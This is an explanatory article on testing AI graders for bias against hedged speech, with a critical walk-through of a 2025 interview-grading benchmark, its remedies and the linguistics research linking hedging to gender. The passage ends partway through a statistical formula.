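# Hedging Language as a Test for Bias in AI Graders

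## What hedges are and why they are used to test AI graders

A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a speaker's commitment to a claim or makes the claim less exact. Suppose an interviewer asks a software engineer how to speed up a slow database query. The engineer could answer, "I would add an index on the column the query searches. That will cut the search time, because the database is reading every row." Or the engineer could say, "I think I would add an index on the column the query searches. That could cut the search time, because it seems the database is sort of reading every row." Both answers contain the same diagnosis and remedy, but the second has four hedges.

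Language models now grade answers like these, as well as essays, code and research papers. The linguist Robin Lakoff claimed in the 1970s that women hedge more than men, and researchers have reported the same since. If a model gives the hedged version of an answer a lower score, it may therefore put women at a disadvantage even when it isn't told who is speaking. Researchers test AI graders with hedges to check for this. The test is easy to run, but people can read too much into the result, so the terms need careful definition.

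### Kinds of hedge

*I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues, 2025) presents a job-interview benchmark built around such pairs. It uses four classes of hedge, and the engineer's hedged answer contains one of each.

| Class | Examples | In the engineer's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical hedges | "I think", "I believe", "perhaps" | "I think I would add an index" |
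| Modal qualifiers | "might", "could", "would seem" | "could cut the search time" |
| Approximators | "sort of", "kind of", "relatively" | "sort of reading every row" |
| Uncertainty markers | "it seems like", "it appears that" | "it seems the database is..." |

The term comes from another linguist, George Lakoff (1973), in *Hedges*, who was interested in logic rather than gender. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch Heider had found that people treat category membership as a matter of degree, ranking robins as more birdlike than chickens and chickens as more birdlike than penguins. Lakoff concluded that sentences can also be true to a degree, somewhere between 0 and 1, and he used "hedges" for words that make things "fuzzier or less fuzzy". In his view, "A penguin is sort of a bird" is true or close to it, while "A robin is sort of a bird" is false because a robin is unquestionably a bird. His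 list was broader than most later ones and included words that sharpen a claim, such as "very" and "really".

Some hedges blur the claim itself, while others lower only the speaker's commitment to it, and this difference matters for testing. If a database really is reading every row, "sort of reading every row" describes it slightly less accurately than the plain version does. Adding "I think" doesn't make the description any less accurate. Prince, Frader and Bosk drew this distinction in a 1982 study of how physicians talk to one another, which Markkanen and Schröder summarise in *Hedging*. The first kind of hedge is called an approximator, as in "His feet were sort of blue", and the second a shield, as in "I think his feet were blue".

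The distinction is hard to apply in practice. "That could cut the search time" might mean that the engineer is unsure, or that the gain depends on the size of the table. The linguist John Skelton objected that the division works only in the abstract, and Markkanen and Schröder agree. They add that an expression becomes a hedge only in context, so a definitive list of hedges is impossible.

Counting hedges still requires a list, and the lists differ. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses a short one: "seem", "appear", "might", "could", "may", "perhaps", "probably" and a few more. It ignores any that closely follow "not" or "never", and it leaves out "I think" and "sort of". Using this list, one would count two hedges in the engineer's answer, compared with four using the classes above. Hedge rates from different studies can be compared only after checking what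 each study counted.

The opposite of a hedge is a booster, a word or phrase that strengthens commitment to a claim, such as "clearly", "obviously" or "definitely". *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) calls boosters "strengtheners" and hedges "weakeners". An unhedged answer need not contain any boosters, but a "confident" one often does. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite research papers in low-confidence and high-confidence versions. The low-confidence versions averaged 13.6 hedges and 0.7 boosters per 1,000 words, and the high-confidence versions averaged 0.8 hedges and 3.2 boosters. Any difference in score between those versions reflects both changes.

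### What an AI grader does

An AI grader is a language model that scores or ranks answers, essays, papers or candidates. Its prompt contains the question, the answer and usually a rubric, which describes what each mark means. The model replies with a mark and often its reasons. In Kharchenko and colleagues' interview prompt, the rubric runs from 1 (fails to demonstrate competence) to 5 (perfect), and the model has to explain its rating.

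Graders work in two ways. In single scoring, which technical papers call "pointwise" evaluation, the grader sees one answer at a time and gives it a score or a verdict. In head-to-head comparison, or "pairwise" evaluation, it sees two answers and picks the better one. According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), single scoring matters most when a score has to be meaningful on its own, as in grading against a rubric or giving feedback to students, while head-to-head comparison is central to collecting the preferences that developers use to train models.

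*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* has examples of both single scoring and head-to-head comparison. In single scoring, the grader receives a trivia question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and judges whether the candidate is right. In a head-to-head comparison, the grader might have to choose between two answers to a request for the first prime number above 50. One answer expresses uncertainty but correctly gives 53. The other gives 51 "with a high degree of certainty", which is wrong because 51 is 3 times 17. A grader that judges only the content picks the unsure answer.

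The grading format can change the result. A grader with five marks to choose from can give both versions of an answer a 4, but a grader that must name a winner has to find some reason to prefer one. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of giving an answer features that graders favor but that have no bearing on quality. Preferences flipped in about 35% of head-to-head comparisons, compared with 9% for single scores.

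A hedging test uses matched pairs, which are two versions of one answer meant to differ only in hedging. Real candidates' answers are unsuitable because a candidate who hedges a lot may also know less, so a low mark could reflect the lack of knowledge. Macharla Vasu and colleagues give the same reason for rewriting papers instead of comparing papers that already differ in style. In a matched pair, the mark for the unhedged version is the baseline, and the mark for the hedged version shows the effect of hedging, provided the pair was written well enough that only the wording changed.

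The usual summary is the hedging penalty, the average score of the unhedged versions minus the average score of their hedged versions. Say a grader gives three unhedged answers 4, 3 and 5, and their hedged versions 3, 3 and 4. The averages are 4 and 3.33, so the penalty is 0.67 marks.

### How large is a difference between groups?

Linking a penalty to gender also requires measuring how much women and men differ in their hedging. Kharchenko and colleagues cite a study of job interviews in which women used 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words and men used 20.32. Whether this gap of 1.78 hedges is large depends on how much individual speakers vary.

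Effect size *d* takes account of that variation. It is the difference between two group averages, measured in standard deviations (the standard deviation being a measure of how widely individuals spread around their group's average):

*d* = (women's average − men's average) ÷ standard deviation

Kharchenko and colleagues pass on the averages without the spread, so the true *d* is unknown. By a common rule of thumb, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Two invented standard deviations show how much *d* depends on the spread. If speakers vary little, with a standard deviation of 4 hedges per 1,000 words, *d* is 1.78 ÷ 4, or about 0.45. Assuming hedging follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, a woman picked at random would then hedge more than a man picked at random about 62% of the time. If speakers vary widely, with a standard deviation of 18 and the same averages,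 *d* drops to about 0.1 and the woman would hedge more only 53% of the time.

### Why hedging makes a tempting probe

The argument for using hedges depends on the reported difference in how often women and men use them. Kharchenko and colleagues make such a difference a formal requirement of their method, which uses a speech pattern only if research has tied it to a demographic group. A test built on a pattern that women and men use equally could still show which writing styles a grader prefers, but not whether it treats women differently.

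Hedges are also common. At the rate in the interview study, a woman would use one about every 45 words, or six or seven in a 300-word answer. They are common in at least some kinds of writing too. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found hedges to be nearly universal in most fields, with exceptions such as a journal of fractal mathematics, where results may be certain enough not to need them. Boosters were not close to universal in any field. Hedges are less common in typed requests to chatbots. Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, found them in 5.1% of full-sentence prompts in one large collection and 2.1% in another. A grader that marks hedges down would therefore affect many interview answers but fewer chatbot prompts.

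A tester can also add a hedge without stating anyone's gender. The engineer's answers contain no name, pronoun or biography. If "I think" still gives the grader information about who is likely to be speaking, it is a proxy, a feature that carries information about group membership without naming the group. Kharchenko and colleagues prefer "shibboleth", from the biblical story in which the Gileadites caught fleeing Ephraimites at the Jordan by asking them to say the word, which Ephraimites pronounced "sibboleth".

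Pronunciation separated the two peoples in the story almost perfectly, but everybody hedges, and the reported difference is only in how often. *StabilityBench* (2026) uses hedges as one ingredient of a "mitigated" style for probing models' assumptions. It treats them as markers of gender only in a stylistic and probabilistic sense, and does not regard such features as reflecting true gender-based expression. That position is coherent for a test of stereotyping, because a model might have absorbed the stereotype that women hedge more whether or not it is accurate. A test for harm to actual women would need the stereotype to be accurate.

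Bias against hedges is also easy to overlook. It would be hard to defend a grader that gave lower marks to answers signed "Emily", but one that gives lower marks to "I think" appears to be rewarding clarity or command of the subject, and its developers may never have thought to check for bias. Van Koevering and Field argue that fixes aimed at names and pronouns will miss this kind of bias. They rewrote workplace prompts in a style that earlier research associates with women, using hedges, tag questions such as "isn't it?", words like "we", and expressive adjectives. Models answered these prompts in plainer and less formal language than the same requests written in a style associated with men. Adding a typical man's or woman's name as the sign-off had almost no effect.

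The experiment is decent evidence that a check on names can miss the effects of style. It is weaker evidence about hedges in grading, because it measured the help people got, not marks, and never varied hedges on their own. A grader may also have good reason to take hedges into account, since "I think" sometimes accurately reports that the speaker does not know.

### Three conclusions a test might support

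Suppose the grader gives the engineer's hedged answer a 3 and the plain one a 4, and does much the same across a hundred pairs. If the pairs are well matched, this is enough to show that the grader penalizes hedging. The penalty applies to the style, so a man who hedges loses as many points as a woman who does.

A penalty for hedging does not by itself establish a group gap, which is a difference between women's and men's average scores. The tester also needs to know how much women and men hedge in the answers the grader will receive, and how else those answers differ. The penalty produces no gap if both groups hedge equally, and other differences can outweigh its effect even if they don't.

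*Gendered Prompting and LLM Code Review* (Janzen, Eroglu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a guess based on hedging alone can be wrong about which group AI reviewers will mark down. Among 28 people who shared their coding conversations with chatbots, women used more modal verbs as hedges than men did. In a separate experiment with 59 programmers, AI reviewers on average approved women's code more often than men's, although unit tests and quality measures found no significant difference between the two. The gap ranged from 2.7 percentage points with Anthropic's models to 16.4 with those served by Groq, the only one of the four providers whose gap was statistically significant by itself. The reviewers were judging code, which has little room for phrases like "I think", so these results don't suggest that hedging helped.

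The remaining conclusion is that the grader reacts to gender, either by marking the hedged answer down because it associates hedging with women or by treating the same hedge differently when it comes from a man. Even a real gap between men's and women's scores does not establish this, because a grader that marks down every "I think" and has no information about gender will produce a gap if women say it more often and nothing else offsets the difference. To show a reaction to gender, the tester has to change what the grader can infer about the speaker while keeping the hedges the same, for instance by putting a man's name and then a woman's on the same hedged answer. Even then, a null result is hard to interpret, because names had little effect in Van Koevering and Field's experiment, while the style of the prompt had a considerable effect.

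## A worked example: the 2025 job-interview benchmark

The four classes of hedge above come from Kharchenko and colleagues' interview benchmark, which is a large-scale version of the test with the engineer's answers. In August 2025 they reported that all seven language models they tested marked hedged answers lower than confident ones, by an average of two-thirds of a point on a five-point scale. It is less clear that the hedges caused this gap, because at least some of the answer pairs also differ in other ways.

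### How the interviews worked

The benchmark consists of 100 questions that a software engineer might face in a job interview. Some are technical, such as explaining Big-O notation, which describes how an algorithm's running time or memory use grows with the size of its input. Others are about the candidate's strengths, habits or plans. Every question has a hedged answer and a "confident" one, the authors' word for unhedged. According to their diagram of the method, they wrote a baseline answer first and then added the hedges, but the paper also gives a different account of where the answers came from. They read the two versions of each answer side by side and confirmed that both contained the same facts, examples and technical details.

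Each simulated interview used ten of the 100 questions, drawn at random, and a model graded the answers by single scoring. Every model graded 20 interviews with hedged answers and 20 with confident ones, giving 200 marks per style for each model and 2,800 in all. The number of different answers is much smaller, because each question came up twice on average in a set of 20 interviews, and about 12 of the 100 would by chance never have come up. A second mark for the same answer adds little information about how graders treat hedges in general, so the strength of the evidence depends more on the 100 pairs than on the 2,800 marks.

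The grading prompt contained the question, the answer, a category such as "Problem Solving" or "Time Management", and the rubric from 1 to 5. Parts of the prompt could lead a grader to consider style. One of the ten categories was "Verbal Communication", with a guiding question about the candidate's communication skills, and the authors told the models to rate every answer on "clarity, relevance, and depth". A grader that took off a mark because it found a hedged answer less clear would be following its instructions.

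The rubric also refers to examples at every level, from "All good examples" for a 5 to "No good examples" for a 1. The answers printed in the paper are only one or two sentences long and contain hardly any examples. This may be why even the confident answers averaged little more than 3.

After the model had graded the ten answers, a second prompt asked it to act as a hiring manager. The model received all the answers, with the marks and reasons it had given them, and chose between "advance", "advance with reservations" and "do not advance". The authors' code also includes a simpler rule for advancing candidates, based on a cut-off score of 3.0.

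### The scores and their arithmetic

Anyone can download and run all seven models. They range in size from 1.5 billion to 104 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns during training).

| Model | Parameters | Hedged | Confident | Hedging penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (distilled) | 1.5 billion | 2.83 | 3.24 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 2.25 | 2.80 | 0.55 |
| Command R+ | 104 billion | 2.65 | 3.25 | 0.60 |
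| OLMoE | 7 billion | 2.80 | 3.44 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 2.42 | 3.07 | 0.65 |
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | 2.86 | 3.89 (probably 3.39) | 1.03 (probably 0.53) |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 2.44 | 3.74 | 1.30 |

The Phi-4 row almost certainly contains a misprint. The authors report averages of 2.610 for hedged answers and 3.276 for confident ones. The printed hedged scores match their reported average, but the confident scores average 3.35. Replacing the printed 3.89 with 3.39 brings that average to 3.276. The authors' later table of remedies also starts Phi-4 at a penalty of 0.530, which is what 3.39 would give. The correction moves Phi-4 from the second-largest penalty to the second-smallest. DeepSeek's penalty also differs slightly between the two tables, at 0.41 in one and 0.390 in the other.

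The average penalty is therefore 3.276 − 2.610, or 0.666 marks. Without Llama 3.3, the other six models average 0.56. Size alone doesn't explain Llama 3.3's high penalty, since Command R+ is larger and has less than half the penalty.

Kharchenko and colleagues say in their abstract that hedged answers received ratings 25.6% lower. Confident answers averaged 3.276 and hedged answers 2.610, a difference of 0.666. That is about 25.5% of the hedged average, which matches the abstract's figure apart from rounding, but it means that confident answers scored about 25.6% *higher*. Hedged answers scored 20.3% lower, which is the difference divided by the confident average.

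Even the corrected percentage is a poor summary, because it depends on the scale starting at 1. If the same five grades had been labelled 0 to 4, the averages would have been 1.610 and 2.276, and the drop would have been 29.3% with no change in how any model behaved. The gap in marks avoids this problem because it is the same on both scales.

The gap of 0.666 matters because, for most models, it crosses the 3.0 cut-off for advancing in the authors' code. All seven hedged averages are below 3.0, and all the confident averages except Llama 3.1's are above it. A candidate who received exactly the average marks would therefore usually advance with confident answers and fail with hedged ones.

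The agreement among seven models makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it is not seven independent confirmations of bias. All the models graded answers from the same 100 pairs, so if the confident answers were better in substance, every competent grader would have preferred them.

### Comparing the pairs word by word

The authors print three sample pairs, and none of them differs only in hedging.

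| Question | Hedged answer | Confident answer |
|---|---|---|
| How do you balance multiple projects? | "I try to prioritize tasks based on urgency and impact", while tracking deadlines | "I use task management tools, set clear priorities", and divides time efficiently |
| What is your greatest strength? | "I think one of my strengths is problem-solving"; enjoys breaking down complex issues | "My greatest strength is problem-solving"; breaks problems into parts and applies efficient algorithms |
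| Explain Big-O notation | For analyzing the efficiency of algorithms, "mainly" worst-case time and space | Describes worst-case time and space, "helping engineers evaluate performance" |

In the pair about multiple projects, only the confident candidate mentions task management tools, the closest either answer comes to the examples the rubric rewards. The hedged candidate mentions urgency, impact and deadlines, which the confident candidate leaves out. A grader could reasonably prefer either answer for its content, so the difference in marks would not measure the effect of "I try to".

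The pair about strengths has a different problem. The question is about the candidate's *greatest* strength, and the hedging candidate offers "one of my strengths", which doesn't quite answer it. That candidate then says what they enjoy doing, while the confident one says what they do and names a method. Removing "I think" from the hedged answer would leave these differences in place.

The Big-O pair is the closest match. Its only hedge is "mainly", which arguably makes the answer more accurate, because engineers also use Big-O notation for average cases. This kind of hedge changes the claim itself, so a grader that took it into account would have some reason to give the hedged answer the higher mark.

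Three pairs out of 100 can't show how common these problems are, but similar problems appear in the cases the paper highlights as striking evidence of bias. Command R+ gave a 2 to a candidate who tries to take difficult feedback "constructively and focus on growth", and a 3 to one who appreciates direct feedback and analyzes it "objectively". Phi-4 gave a 2 to an answer that begins by calling microservices "an approach where applications are broken into smaller services", a description with no hedge. The DeepSeek example compares a hedged answer to one question with a confident answer to a different question.

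Many of the low-scoring answers in that collection begin with "I try to", an ambiguous phrase that is not on the authors' list of hedges. "I try to take it constructively" may be a modest way of saying that the candidate does take it constructively, or an admission that they sometimes fail to.

Some of the penalty may well be real, in that adding "I think" lowers the scores these models give. But the 0.666 combines the effect of the hedges with the effect of whatever else changed, and the benchmark gives no way to separate them.

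### The reasons the models gave

The authors also sorted the models' written explanations into themes. The most common complaint was that answers lacked detail, which appeared in 60 of 66 hedged cases (91%) and 53 of 66 confident ones (80%). On a simple test that treats the cases as independent, this difference is not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The 80% figure may be more informative, because it suggests that the models found nearly all the answers lacking in detail, whatever their style.

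Other themes differed more between the two styles. For Llama 3.3, the model with the largest penalty, the authors examined 11 confident and 11 hedged interviews. The model praised clear answers in 8 of the confident interviews and none of the hedged ones. It credited candidates with good soft skills in 8 confident interviews and 4 hedged ones. Command R+ praised clarity in 11 confident interviews and 8 hedged ones. The authors call it the most equitable model, although DeepSeek had a smaller penalty.

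A model told to grade clarity can be expected to find hedged answers less clear, but Llama 3.3's comments on technical knowledge are harder to defend. They credit the candidate with at least a basic understanding in 7 of the 11 confident interviews but only 2 of the hedged ones, and they praise exceptional or deep knowledge in 5 confident interviews and no hedged ones. Kharchenko and colleagues conclude that the model was treating caution as ignorance. That conclusion depends on the paired answers having the same technical content, and an answer that names "efficient algorithms" contains slightly more evidence of technical knowledge than one about enjoying complex issues.

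### The dropped-article test

The authors wanted to check that their test could come out negative, because a test that finds a penalty everywhere might be detecting something other than bias. They made a second set of pairs in which one version left out articles such as "the" and "a". Speakers of languages without articles, including Korean and many Slavic languages, often drop them in English, so the authors call this an accent marker. They reasoned that accents carry no information about gender, so models should react to them less consistently than to hedges.

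The results were mixed, as the researchers had predicted. Four models treated the two versions differently, with *p*-values from 0.00003 for Gemma down to about 10⁻¹⁵ for Llama 3.3. (A *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect.) The other three models had *p*-values above the usual threshold of 0.05, with 0.054 for Phi-4, 0.26 for OLMoE and 0.58 for DeepSeek.

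This is useful evidence that the procedure does not produce a significant difference for every change of wording. It is less useful as a comparison with hedging, because the authors report *p*-values without the underlying scores. A *p*-value depends on how consistent an effect is and how many answers the model graded, as well as on the size of the effect, and it doesn't show the effect's direction. The *p*-values alone therefore can't establish the authors' claim that Llama 3.3 showed the "strongest accent bias", or show that any model penalized missing articles less than hedges.

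The explanation in terms of gender is also weak. Four of the seven models reacted to missing articles, which, by the paper's own argument, do not indicate a speaker's gender. Graders evidently respond to style for other reasons, and those reasons could also explain the hedging penalty. For example, a model grading communication might penalize a missing article simply because it is a grammatical error. The hedging test also did not vary or measure any speaker's gender, so the link between hedging and women comes entirely from outside research.

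### Three attempts to remove the penalty

Kharchenko and colleagues then tried three remedies, adding each to the one before. The first was an instruction to give equally strong answers the same mark whether or not they hedge. It also told the model to consider whether a hedge "adds nuance" and to check whether hedging had influenced a low mark.

They then added examples of equivalent answers and told the model to explain its reasoning before giving a mark, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. Some of the examples are not equivalent. In one pair, the direct candidate has researched the company and "learned about your recent expansion", while the hedged candidate did some research and believes they "saw something about a recent expansion". The hedged candidate seems to remember less. In the same prompt, they told the model to ignore hedges unless the hedges change the meaning, so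 the example conflicts with the rule.

The last remedy was fine-tuning, or training the model further so that its behavior changes even without special instructions. The table gives the remaining penalty at each stage.

| Model | No remedy | Instruction | Examples and reasoning added | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (distilled) | 0.390 | 0.220 | 0.290 | 0.029 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.645 | 0.585 | 0.725 | 0.245 |
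| Llama 3.1 | 0.550 | 0.540 | 0.635 | 0.045 |
| OLMoE | 0.640 | 0.715 | 0.160 | 0.615 |
| Phi-4 | 0.530 | 0.365 | 0.295 | 0.205 |
| Command R+ | 0.605 | 0.630 | 0.550 | not trained |
| Llama 3.3 | 1.300 | 1.115 | 0.955 | not trained |
| **Average, as reported** | 0.666 | 0.596 | 0.516 | 0.228 |
| **Average of the five fine-tuned models** | 0.551 | 0.485 | 0.421 | 0.228 |

Fine-tuning cut the average penalty by about 59%, from 0.551 to 0.228, in the five models that were fine-tuned. The reported averages give a larger cut of 66%, from 0.666 to 0.228, because the fine-tuned average covers five models and the other averages cover seven. The authors lacked the computing resources to fine-tune the two largest models, one of which, Llama 3.3, had by far the largest penalty. Comparing the same five models also reduces the extra benefit of fine-tuning over prompting from the reported 56% to 46%.

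Individual models varied widely around these averages. Prompting with examples and reasoning cut OLMoE's penalty from 0.640 to 0.160, but left Gemma and Llama 3.1 with larger penalties than before. OLMoE's penalty went back up to 0.615 after fine-tuning, perhaps because the authors had to train it with much reduced settings. A developer would have to test a remedy on the particular model in use.

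### What the fine-tuning rewarded

Fine-tuning works by adjusting a model to reduce a number called the loss. Here the authors calculated the loss from the model's response to the two versions of an answer:

loss = 0.5 × score gap + 0.5 × distribution gap + 0.2 × internal gap + 0.1 × size term

The score gap is the squared difference between the two expected scores. A model assigns a probability to each mark, and the expected score is the average of the marks weighted by those probabilities. Suppose it gives the confident answer a 20% chance of a 3 and an 80% chance of a 4, and the hedged answer a 70% chance of a 3 and a 30% chance of a 4. The expected scores are 3.8 and 3.3. The difference is 0.5, its square is 0.25, and the contribution to the loss is half that, 0.125.

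The distribution gap measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are (their Kullback–Leibler divergence). It matters because two answers can have the same expected score even if the model puts most of its probability on one score for the first answer and spreads it over several scores for the second. The internal gap compares the model's final-layer representations, the lists of numbers it computes from each answer just before producing its output. All three gaps are zero if the model responds identically to both versions.

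The size term is 0.1 times the sum of the two squared expected scores, and it has a weight of 0.1 in the loss. In the example it adds 0.01 × (3.8² + 3.3²), or about 0.25, which is twice the contribution of the score gap. Machine learning often uses terms like this to keep numbers from growing too large. Here the numbers are marks, so the term favors harsh grading. It adds 0.18 to the loss when both answers get a 3 and 0.02 when both get a 1.

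The formula does not measure the quality of the answers. A model that ignored the answers and gave everybody a 1 would be useless for hiring, yet it would have no gap of any kind and the lowest possible loss.

The five fine-tuned models may be far less extreme. They were already working graders, and limited training doesn't necessarily destroy that ability. The paper describes its method as preserving meaningful distinctions between answers, but its table of remedies contains only penalties. The table doesn't show whether the gap closed because hedged answers gained marks or because confident ones lost them, or whether the models still ranked strong answers above weak ones.

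To find out, one would need answers of known quality. *Equitable Evaluation via Elicitation* (2026) has comparable data for a system that interviews people about their skills and is meant to be unaffected by how they present themselves. The system has to predict a label recording whether each person really has the skill, so it would do badly if it treated everyone alike. Kharchenko and colleagues could have added a similar safeguard by including wrong answers in both styles and checking that the fine-tuned models still marked them down.

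### Limits and later evidence

The authors acknowledge several limits. They studied only software engineering interviews, in a text simulation that omits much of the interaction in a real interview. Employers' own systems may use proprietary scoring methods and inputs other than text. Hedging is also just one of the speech patterns that researchers have linked to gender, and the authors warn that correcting one bias can introduce or worsen another.

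They add that their models were notably smaller than many commercial systems and that the leading models might behave differently. As of December 2026, the models are also several generations old. The authors have released their hedging and dropped-article data, so rerunning the test would be fairly easy, but nobody seems to have published a direct replication on newer models.

The closest later evidence comes from a different task, reviewing research papers. In October 2026, Macharla Vasu and colleagues found that AI reviewers preferred high-confidence rewrites of papers, often strongly enough to switch the decision between accept and reject. The rewrites also added boosters, so the result supports a general preference for confident writing more than a penalty for "I think".

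*Invisible Filters* (Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini Flash 1.5 rate real interview transcripts from 100 British and 100 Indian job seekers. It measured hedging and assertive language along with other features, but the features it names as strong influences on the scores are varied vocabulary, sentence complexity and readability. This suggests that a hedge may matter less in a long spoken answer, where there is plenty of other material to judge, than in a written answer of one or two sentences. It doesn't refute the benchmark, since the transcripts weren't matched pairs.

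The size of the penalty may not carry over to newer models either. *Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision* (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, on answers to ten common interview questions. The models had five grades to choose from, yet 77.2% of their 4,600 ratings were "Leaning Hire", the middle grade, and none were "No Hire". When ratings cluster like this, adding hedges will often change nothing and occasionally lower an answer by a whole grade. However, the ten answers all came from one popular collection of model answers, so we should expect some clustering, and more varied answers might have spread the grades out.

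The grader's setup also matters. *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (2026) used a separate AI agent for each criterion and, with a state-of-the-art model, rated interviews as reliably as human experts. Separating the criteria could confine the effect of a hedge to the communication criterion, but reliability alone doesn't guarantee this, because a grader can consistently mark hedges down.

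## Checking that hedging is linked to gender

The interview benchmark measured how models grade hedges, but it relied on earlier research for the link between hedging and women. Hedging can only be used to test for bias against women if that link holds. Most of the evidence suggests that women hedge more than men on average, but the difference is small and varies with the setting, the topic and the words that researchers count.

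### Robin Lakoff's claim and the replies

In *Language and Woman's Place*, published as an article in 1973 and a book in 1975, Robin Lakoff argued that men speak assertively because they are dominant in society, while women are subordinate and learn to speak tentatively and politely. *Women Are More Likely Than Men to Use Tentative Language, Aren't They?* (Leaper and Robnett, 2011) sorts her examples of tentative language into four forms: expressions of uncertainty ("I'm not sure if this is right"), hedges ("I guess", "kind of"), tag questions ("It's hot today, isn't it?") and intensifiers ("That report was so hard"). Lakoff included intensifiers because she thought they made an assertion less direct.

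Lakoff relied mainly on introspection and did not count how often anyone used these forms, so her account might have described a stereotype of women's speech instead of how women speak. She asked other researchers to test her ideas.

O'Barr and Atkins replied in 1980 that people without power use these forms, whether they are women or men, and proposed the name "powerless language". Lakoff had also blamed women's subordinate status, so the two accounts differ mainly over men in a weak position, who should hedge too according to O'Barr and Atkins. If so, interviews would be a poor place to look for a difference between women and men, because all job applicants are in a weak position compared with the interviewer.

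The linguist Janet Holmes questioned whether hedges are a sign of weakness. She argued in the 1990s that women often use them to express warmth, and that a hedge can help a speaker state a view confidently. In her analysis, it was typically men who used hedges to show that they were being imprecise or unsure.

In *Gender and Hedging*, Dixon and Foster (1997) applied Holmes's method to 52 conversations between pairs of South African students. They tested whether the use of "sort of" and "you know" varied with the speaker's gender, the listener's gender, and whether the conversation was competitive. The speaker's gender had no overall effect. Students hedged less in competitive conversations, and both women and men used "sort of" to express tentativeness more often when talking to a man. When talking to a woman, men were more likely than women to use "you know" to draw the listener in.

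The experiment is better evidence for the effects it found than for the absence of a gender difference. If the true gender difference had an effect size of 0.15, a study of 104 students would reach statistical significance only about one time in eight. But 104 students were enough to detect the effects of competition and the listener's gender, which suggests that these mattered more than the speaker's gender, at least for "sort of" and "you know".

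### Deciding what to count

Many studies count hedges by searching transcripts for a list of words. This method ignores context, but the same words can soften a claim or assert it. A manager who says "I think we should cancel the release" may be announcing a decision, while an engineer who says "I think the release is on Tuesday" is probably unsure of the date. Põldvere, Fuoli and Paradis (2016) used a collection of spoken British English and a laboratory experiment to investigate how context affects whether phrases like "I think" and "I suppose" make room for other views or fend them off.

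In Achte Minute's *When Women Speak We Er Think* (2017), the researcher Miriam Kohn describes analyzing speeches from university debating tournaments, including the world championships. She counted "I think" and "we think", and found that women used them significantly more than men. However, debaters often introduce arguments with "we think", so some of the phrases she counted may have been assertions rather than hedges. Her result is good evidence that women used the phrases more, but weaker evidence that they were less committed to what they were saying.

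"Could" causes a similar problem, because a word list counts every use of it as a hedge. In "That could cut the search time", it expresses a possibility, but in "At my last company I could deploy without approval", it states a fact about what the speaker was allowed to do.

Researchers can avoid these errors by reading each phrase in context, as Holmes's method requires. But this requires a judgement each time, and someone who knows the speaker's gender might hear doubt in a woman's "I think" and authority in a man's. Hiding the speaker's gender from the people coding the phrases, and having two of them code the same passages, would reduce that risk.

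Testers of AI graders may not always need to know what the speaker meant. If a grader takes off marks for every "I think", confident and doubtful speakers lose the same marks for saying it, so a plain count of the phrase is the right measure. That count must cover the same phrases as the matched pairs, because a study of "you know" is little help in testing a grader that penalizes "might".

### The 2011 meta-analysis

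Individual studies of tentative language had conflicting results, so Leaper and Robnett combined them in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies of the same question. They included studies that observed adults of both sexes talking face to face and tested statistically for a gender difference. They left out studies in which people reported on their own speech. The meta-analysis covered 29 studies from 1977 to 2008, with 39 separate samples and 3,502 people.

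Women used more tentative language than men, with an average effect size of *d* = 0.23 across all forms (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.32). This is just above 0.2, the usual threshold for a small effect. A few extreme samples strongly influenced the average, which fell to 0.15 when Leaper and Robnett removed the most extreme 10% of samples and to 0.12 when they removed 20%. One of the largest effects came from a 1977 study of 98 students in groups of about six, which found differences of around one standard deviation.

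Six samples came from reports that mentioned a nonsignificant result without enough detail to calculate its size. Leaper and Robnett entered these as zero, which also pulled the average down. Without those six samples, the average would have been 0.27. They also checked whether researchers had tended to publish only positive findings, and found no sign of it.

The figures for the separate forms are more useful for a hedging test. The last column, which is not in the paper, converts each *d* into the chance that a randomly chosen woman uses the form more than a randomly chosen man.

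| Form | Results combined | *d* | 95% interval | Chance that the woman uses it more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensifiers | 9 | 0.38 | 0.14 to 0.62 | 61% |
| Expressions of uncertainty | 14 | 0.33 | 0.17 to 0.50 | 59% |
| Mixed or general measures | 16 | 0.31 | 0.13 to 0.49 | 59% |
| Tag questions | 14 | 0.23 | 0.07 to 0.39 | 56% |
| Hedges | 12 | 0.15 | 0.02 to 0.29 | 54% |

Hedges have the smallest gap, and the lower end of their interval is close to zero. The overall figure of 0.23 overstates the gap for hedges because it also includes tag questions and intensifiers, which a hedging test normally doesn't contain.

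However, the figure could be somewhat above 0.15. The differences between the five rows were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.37), so chance could explain why hedges came last. The categories also don't match the interview benchmark's. Leaper and Robnett class qualifiers such as "somewhat" as expressions of uncertainty, whereas the benchmark would probably treat it as an approximator, like "relatively". A test with a broad range of hedges therefore covers both rows, and its true gap might lie between 0.15 and 0.33.

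The individual results also differ widely. The appendix labels 11 results as hedges, one fewer than the summary table counts. Women hedged more in six of them, men hedged more in two, and three are recorded as zero. The largest result, 0.67, comes from a 1995 study of 116 undergraduates solving problems in pairs. Weighted by number of participants, the 11 results average 0.16, close to the published figure, but the average falls to 0.10 without the 1995 study. The hedge study with the most participants, 183 women and 183 men in informal American conversation, found no difference.

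### What an effect size of 0.15 means

The percentages in the table come from a short calculation. Pick one woman and one man at random and subtract his hedging rate from hers. If hedging follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, the result will on average be *d* standard deviations. Its own spread is √2 standard deviations, because it combines the variation of two people. The chance that the woman hedges more is then

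P = Φ(*d* ÷ √2)

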